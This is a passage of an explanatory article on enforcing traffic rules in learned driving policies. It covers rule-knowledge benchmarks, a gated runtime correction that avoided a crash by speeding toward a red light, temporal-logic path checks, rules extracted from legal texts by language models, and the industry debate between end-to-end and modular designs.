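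The Highway Code policy has not yet driven, even in simulation. It predicted five steps of driving from each recorded image, but its actions did not affect the next image. In closed-loop testing, they would. Only that kind of test could show whether the car stays stopped until the pedestrian has crossed and then moves off again. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) describes closed-loop testing as the more faithful measure of driving quality.

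Smirnova and colleagues did test their sign-trained planner in closed loop. It obeyed the relevant sign in 96.6% of all runs, but in only about 81% of those at pedestrian crossings and roundabouts, where it had to respond to other road users. In 24.7% of all runs, it obeyed the sign but did not reach its destination. Dagda and colleagues' reward does not include reaching a destination, so training could produce a car that drives legally but gets stuck.

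Their study also doesn't establish how the policy would handle real camera images or any rule outside the three checks, or whether the training caused catastrophic forgetting. The checks act only during training, so they don't protect the car on the road, unlike a runtime check, which tests actions while the car drives.

### Knowing a rule and acting on it

A policy that never gives way may not have learned the rule, or it may have learned the rule without using it to set the throttle. *Passing the Driving Knowledge Test* (Wei, Liu and Ohn-Bar, 2025) presents a test of whether models have learned such rules, built from the driver's handbooks of all 50 US states and Washington, DC. The test has about 26,000 written questions, plus simulated pictures of signs and intersections.

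In the preprint *DriveQA* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o recognised about 94% of the signs in pictures, but worked out who had right of way at an intersection in only 51% to 60% of cases. It answered 97% of written questions about intersections correctly when it was also given handbook passages, so its main difficulty was probably applying the rules to a picture.

Fine-tuning on the test's training questions improved answers much more than driving plans. LLaVA-1.6, a smaller model, improved from 19–31% to 74–86% on the intersection pictures, where guessing would score 25%. But the average error of its planned paths on nuScenes recordings fell only from 2.98 m to 2.91 m. Wei and colleagues point out that those recordings contain few signs, so better knowledge of the rules could do little to improve the plans.

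In a more varied set of street scenes, fine-tuning another model on the knowledge test alone lowered its score for choosing the right driving action from 0.55 to 0.41. Training on both the test and examples of the actions raised the score to 0.73, slightly above the 0.71 from the examples alone. Wei and colleagues conclude that current models cannot yet absorb written rules and apply them effectively to decisions.

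*DriveCombo* (Ma, Zhang et al., 2026) tested newer models on combinations of rules. GPT-5 pro answered 86.9% of questions about single rules correctly, but only 44.2% when two rules conflicted, for example when one required an action that the other prohibited. Human drivers scored above 98%. Qwen3-VL-2B, the base model for Dagda and colleagues' policy, scored 61.7% on single rules and 25.1% on conflicts, which is no better than guessing among the four options. It could therefore answer some questions about traffic rules before it was trained to drive, so a lack of knowledge alone probably doesn't explain why the policy never gave way. However, the single-rule score covers many topics and doesn't show whether the model had learned this particular rule.

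*Reasoning to Regulate* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to reward a model for interpreting a traffic rule correctly and matching it to the right lane, but not for driving accordingly. Song and colleagues used GRPO to reward models for planning paths and speeds close to the recorded ones, with no reward for obeying rules. *DriveDPO* (2025) favours safer paths, which need not be legal.

Developers can also make the relevant signs easier for the policy to use. Public driving datasets rarely label traffic lights and signs, according to *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026). Supplying this information improved several kinds of planner in open-loop and closed-loop tests.

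Another option is to replace the expert. *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) trains driving models on drives produced by several rule-based planners. For each type of situation, it uses the planner that does best in closed-loop simulation, and it keeps only drives that complete the route. If such a planner also gave way to pedestrians, copying it would teach the policy to do the same, and the imitation penalty would no longer conflict with the rule.

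## Correcting a driving policy from outside the network

Rules used as rewards, like the Highway Code checks that Dagda and colleagues wrote, apply only during training. Engineers can also leave the trained network alone and change its output while the car is driving. For example, they can add a learned correction that switches on only in danger, test each planned path against written rules, or have a language model revise the plan using the local traffic manual.

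### A correction with a gate

Guan and Li (2026), in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, freeze the original policy π and train a separate branch δ that shifts its planned path:

π'(s) = π(s) + g(s)δ(s)

Here s is the state, meaning the car's situation at one moment, and g is a gate that is either 0 (closed) or 1 (open). While the gate is closed, the car drives exactly as before.

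The gate depends on two sets of states. The feasible set contains every state from which the original policy would stay safe forever. The recoverable set contains the states outside the feasible set from which some correction could return the car to it without an accident. The gate opens when the car enters the recoverable set and closes when the car is back in the feasible set.

In a small example loosely based on one of Guan and Li's experiments, the car's position is given as the number of steps from the centre of its lane. Under the original policy, the car steers back towards the centre when it is one step away, but drifts further out when it is two or more steps away. At four steps it is too late to turn back, and at five the car is off the road.

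We find the feasible set by marking every position on the road as feasible, then repeatedly unmarking any position from which the policy's next move leads to an unmarked one. The first round unmarks step 4, the second unmarks step 3 and the third unmarks step 2, leaving steps 0 and 1.

A second calculation gives each state a recoverability value G. G is 1 in the feasible set and 0 in an unsafe state. Everywhere else, it is the best value the car can reach in one move, multiplied by a discount factor of 0.9. A higher G means a faster return to the feasible set, so training the correction to raise G makes it bring the car back as quickly as possible.

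| Steps from lane centre | Original policy's next move | Feasible | G | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Stays | Yes | 1 | Closes |
| 1 | Steers back to 0 | Yes | 1 | Closes |
| 2 | Drifts to 3 | No | 0.9 | Opens |
| 3 | Drifts to 4 | No | 0.81 | Opens |
| 4 | Drifts off the road | No | 0 | Stays as it was |

In Guan and Li's own version, the car passes an on-ramp and a construction zone. At some positions on the ramp, a different policy could keep the car safe, but no route leads back to where the original policy is safe. The method does not correct the car at those positions, so it can repair less than a new policy might.

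A real street has too many states to list, so two networks estimate feasibility (F) and recoverability (G) on a scale from 0 to 1. The gate opens when F is below 0.3 and G is at least 0.1, and closes when F rises above 0.9. The gap between the two F thresholds keeps the gate from switching back and forth when F changes slightly.

### Speeding up towards a red light

Guan and Li illustrate the gate with a scene from nuPlan, a collection of recorded city drives with a simulator. The car approaches a red light at 7.7 m/s (28 km/h). A vehicle from the side moves towards the main road, then stops to let the car pass. The original policy keeps slowing down for the light. At 11.3 seconds the side vehicle sets off. The original policy brakes harder, but the two vehicles collide at 14.1 seconds.

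With the correction added, the gate opens at 9.0 seconds, when F falls below 0.3. It opens three times, for 2.1 seconds in total. The corrections move the path left and raise the car's speed from 7.3 to 8.2 m/s, and the car passes the side vehicle with 0.53 m to spare. The car crashed when Guan and Li removed either of the first two corrections, but without the third it still passed with 0.45 m to spare.

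The correction therefore avoided the collision by accelerating towards a red light. Guan and Li count only collisions and leaving the drivable area as unsafe, so running the light would still have counted as a success. They do not say whether the light was still red when the car passed it.

The side vehicle also repeated its recorded movements regardless of what the car did, whereas a real driver might have waited after seeing the car speed up. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) criticises replayed traffic for being "completely indifferent to your actions".

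Other driving scores have left out traffic lights. NAVSIM, a benchmark built on nuPlan's data, at first scored collisions, drivable area, time to collision, comfort and progress. Its second version added traffic-light compliance, according to *FeasibleFlow* (2026).

### Results in 1,708 scenarios

The original policy drove unsafely in 244 of Guan and Li's 1,708 test scenarios. The correction fixed 117 of these, which is the 48% reduction in safety incidents that they report. But it also caused failures in 13 scenarios that the original policy had handled safely. Counting these, the number of unsafe scenarios fell by 43%, from 244 to 140.

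For comparison, Guan and Li used reinforcement learning to retrain all the weights of the original policy on the same data.

| Result | Original policy | All weights retrained | Gated correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe scenarios repaired, out of 244 | – | 111 | 117 |
| Safe scenarios made unsafe, out of 1,464 | – | 593 | 13 |
| Unsafe scenarios in total | 244 | 726 | 140 |

Retraining all the weights almost tripled the number of unsafe scenarios, a severe case of catastrophic forgetting. However, the retraining data contained only scenarios in which the original policy had failed. Mixing in ordinary drives would probably have reduced the forgetting.

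The gated correction had little effect on average driving quality in the originally safe scenarios, where the overall score and the scores for risk, drivable area, comfort, efficiency and compliance all stayed within 0.5 points of their old values on a 100-point scale. But the gate never opened in 94% of those scenarios, so the correction could not affect them. If the other 85 scenarios account for the whole difference, an average change of 0.5 points across all the safe scenarios means an average change of almost 9 points across those 85. If the simulator gives the same result every time, the 13 new failures must also be among the 85, so the correction caused a failure in about 15% of the safe drives in which it intervened.

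### What the guarantee assumes

Guan and Li prove that the car stays safe as long as every disturbance leaves it in either the feasible or the recoverable set. The proof assumes deterministic dynamics, meaning the current state and the car's action determine what happens next. In traffic, a driver at the side of the road may pull out or wait, and the car cannot observe which, so two situations that look identical to the car can end differently.

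The proof also assumes that the gate uses the exact sets, but the real gate uses estimates. To train the network that estimates F, Guan and Li let the original policy drive for a limited time in simulation. If it had no accident, they labelled every state along the way as feasible, including any from which it would have crashed just after the drive ended.

With exact sets, the gate would have stayed closed in the originally safe scenarios. It opened in 85 of them, so those were false alarms unless the car would have crashed later. In 42 of the unsafe scenarios, the gate never opened, either because the networks failed to detect the danger or because they estimated that recovery was too unlikely.

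The estimate of F uses the original network's internal features, so the gate can't respond to a hazard that those features don't register. The gate might suit a model like Alpamayo, whose features registered obstacles that had too little influence on its plans.

### A speed limit as a safety condition

To enforce the new 10 km/h sign with this method, engineers would have to count driving faster than 10 km/h in the zone as unsafe. They would then build simulated streets with the sign and retrain F, G and the correction. The original network's weights would not change, but its features would have to distinguish the new sign from the old 30 km/h sign.

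The gate would also have to stay open much longer in the 10 km/h zone than after a near-collision, when the original policy can take over again within seconds. Inside the zone, the original policy would speed up as soon as it took over, so no state is feasible until just before the end, and the correction has to hold the speed down until then.

Guan and Li's settings would prevent this in a long zone. Their discount factor is 0.99 per step, which puts G below 0.1 when a recovery takes more than about 230 steps. The gate times in the red-light case are all multiples of 0.3 seconds. If that is the length of a step, 230 steps last 69 seconds, and a car at 10 km/h covers about 190 m in that time. At the start of a longer zone, the gate would stay closed and the car would enter too fast. It would then be in an unsafe state, where G is 0 and the gate does not open. Engineers could change the discount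 factor and let the car recover from speeding, but they would have to design this trigger separately from the collision trigger.

### Checks written as road rules

A runtime check can enforce a rule without any training if it has the necessary facts. Researchers often write such rules in temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always" and "within a given time" to ordinary logic. *ProbGuard* (2025) gives the example of setting off at a green light. In simplified form, the rule is

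always: if the light turns green and there are no obstacles, the car starts within 100 time units

For example, a rule might require a car to start moving within 100 time units of a light turning green. If the car is still standing at 80, it could still obey the rule, so a simple monitor can report a violation only after it has happened. *ProbGuard* tries to predict violations by estimating their probability.

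Another solution is to check the planned path before the car follows it, as *AutoAgent0* (2026) does in the CARLA simulator. The driving model outputs eight positions at half-second intervals. A verifier fills in the positions between them, then adjusts the path to fit the car's measured speed and physical limits, with braking limited to 4.0 m/s². It predicts where other vehicles will go and looks up the end of the path on a detailed map. The path scores 1 for drivable area if it ends in a driving or parking lane, 0.5 if it ends on the shoulder, and 0 if it ends on the pavement or off the road.

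Because this part of the score uses only the end point, a path that cuts across the pavement and returns to the lane would still get a 1. An engineer can find such a gap by reading the rule and close it by checking more points along the path. A similar gap in a trained policy might go unnoticed until a test happened to expose it.

The rule for the new sign would be one line:

always: if the car is in the zone, its speed is at most 10 km/h

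The car still needs a detector trained on pictures of the sign, and it has to keep the sign in memory until the zone ends. *AutoAgent0* avoids much of this problem because it gets its facts from the map and the simulator.

The check also works only if there is an acceptable path to fall back on. A car travelling at 50 km/h and braking at 4.0 m/s² needs about 23 m to slow to 10 km/h. If it first detects the sign from 15 m away, every possible path breaks the rule. A pass-or-fail check is not enough in that case, because the software has to choose the path that breaks the rule least.

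Guan and Li object that runtime checks generally don't account for whether the original policy can cope with the situation an intervention creates. Suppose a check slows the car to 10 km/h on a street where all the recorded drivers drove at 30. The policy's training data has few examples like this, so its next proposals may be worse. Smirnova and colleagues similarly warn that filtering a planner's paths after it generates them can cause new failures in unfamiliar conditions.

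### Turning the law into rules

Someone also has to write the rules. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) cites separate formal versions of the rules for interstates and for intersections. Adapting rules to a new country may take less work than writing them from scratch. Smirnova and colleagues based their 34 sign rules on Russian law and looked for equivalent signs in six other countries, finding matches for between 84% (in France) and 100% (in Turkey). For the matching signs, developers could keep the rule and change only the sign's appearance. The 34 rules leave out signs that apply only at certain times or to certain vehicles, and these may differ more between countries.

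In *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026) use a language model to derive driving requirements from legal texts, because hand-written logic takes a lot of work to maintain when laws change. They split five Chinese documents into 310 provisions. The model had to match each provision to the right traffic situations, using 227 labels such as "T-intersection".

Without extra training, the model found 96% of the correct labels, but only 19% of the labels it assigned were correct. It often matched provisions that mentioned traffic lights to intersections or crosswalks that the text did not specify. Jian and colleagues then trained a short prompt for each label, made of numbers rather than words. With these prompts, the model found 95% of the correct labels, and 76% of the labels it assigned were correct. A car that used these matches without human review could still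 apply a rule in the wrong place. Jian and colleagues have also field-tested an onboard monitor that checks compliance in real time.

### Plans revised from a traffic manual

*Driving Everywhere with Large Language Model Policy Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) leaves the rules in ordinary language. Its system, LLaDA, receives the original plan, a description of the scene, a note of anything unexpected and the local driver's handbook. GPT-4 picks one or two keywords, the system finds the handbook paragraphs that contain them, and GPT-4 uses those paragraphs to revise the plan. In one example, a driver from San Francisco plans to turn right at a red light in New York, and LLaDA changes the plan because the city prohibits this unless a sign allows it.

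Li and colleagues tested LLaDA on recordings from Boston, where traffic keeps right, using a planner fine-tuned on drives in Singapore, where traffic keeps left. With LLaDA's instructions, the average error of the planned paths fell from 0.63 m to 0.62 m and the collision rate from 0.58% to 0.56%. Differences this small could be chance, and the recorded traffic could not react to the revised plans. In a survey, 24 people rated LLaDA's advice in eight situations, and in about 70% of the ratings they judged that it strictly followed the local law.

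Adding a new sign to this system would require a paragraph in the handbook and no training. But the scene description has to include enough detail about the sign for the search to find the right rule. If it mentions only a round sign with a red border, the search may return the rule for the old 30 sign. The keyword search can also miss an exception that the handbook lists under another term. The planner then has to turn "drive at no more than 10 km/h" into a suitable path.

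LLaDA was too slow to control a moving car, and Li and colleagues found that it depended heavily on the quality of the scene description. Waymo considers models that combine images and language too slow for real-time control, so it uses them to give a faster system hints, for example about a police officer's hand signals.

Newer work has improved how such systems find and use the rules. *DriveMCP* (2026) describes a driver-assistance system that keeps each region's rules in a separate package. The system searches these packages by meaning and also by exact words, which helps with sign codes. One package covers Germany's variable speed limits and limits that apply only "when wet". Developers can add a region without retraining the full system.

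Looking up rules while driving can also do harm when the rules are wrong, and Ma and colleagues found that a handbook covering several countries did not consistently work better than the one relevant rule. They therefore trained the model to match, without the handbook, the answers that a copy of it gave with the handbook. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy without a rule in the prompt rose from 57.9% to 75.7%, above the 70.3% that the untrained model reached when given the right rule. But this puts the rules back into the weights, so a change in the law would require more training. The training also covered the same six countries as the test, so the result does not show how well the model would do in other countries.

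### The dispute over system design

A runtime check needs facts about the scene in a form that software can test. Developers disagree about whether a driving system should produce such facts or use one network to turn camera images directly into driving commands.

Tesla has relied on a single network since version 12. On the 2023 drive, Musk emphasised that this version had no written rules for stop signs. The academics Nebot and Berrio Perez give the main arguments for this approach. Engineers can't write a rule for every traffic situation because the number of possible situations is effectively unlimited. Networks trained on enough driving respond appropriately to construction zones and emergency vehicles without explicit programming. The company also gets a training signal when a driver takes over, without having to label every image. Wayve and Waabi are developing end-to-end systems too,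 according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*.

Waymo no longer defends the old modular design, and describes its many specialised modules as "unmaintainable at scale". In its current system, the parts exchange learned lists of numbers and are trained together. But the system also outputs objects and road features in a structured form, and a separate layer checks every planned path, according to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). Waymo says this layer tests the paths against physical limits and traffic laws, but also describes it as AI-based, so the checks are not simply a list of written rules. The layer did not prevent the school-bus violations of early 2026.

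Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that purely end-to-end systems do not meet the company's safety standard for a service of its size. Axios points out that the standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt also favour a company with its head start.

Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance systems, also combines learned components with engineered safety rules. Its Responsibility-Sensitive Safety model uses formulas to define safe distances from other vehicles. Yoshida reports that Mathias Pillin of Bosch wants "a structured architecture in the middle", with separate blocks for perception and planning that engineers can still train together. When an audience member asked how readable the connections between the blocks were, Pillin gave no clear answer.

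Koopman told Yoshida that end-to-end learning takes much less work to get "the first 90%" of a robotaxi working. That makes it attractive to companies, but leaves them with a system they can't inspect. He wants an intermediate layer that lets people see what the network is passing on. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University, expects end-to-end systems to do well in normal conditions and fail when a situation no longer matches their training. She also guessed that end-to-end learning had caused Waymo cars to turn into oncoming traffic, as shown in videos, but Waymo told Yoshida that purely end-to-end models "aren't enough".

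Waymo has the strongest published safety record of these companies. Waymo (2026) reports that over more than 220 million driverless miles up to March 2026, its cars had 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers had in the same areas, and 82% fewer with any reported injury. These are the company's own figures, and they compare its cars with human drivers, not with end-to-end systems. Waymo's cars also have lidar (laser distance sensors), radar and detailed maps, so the figures don't show how much the structured design or the validation layer contributes. To find out, someone would have to test structured and end-to-end designs with the same sensors on the same streets.

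Koopman adds that a safety record applies only to the system that produced it. He argues that if Waymo switched to end-to-end learning, the result would be "a completely different vehicle", and any claim that the earlier data still applied would be suspect.
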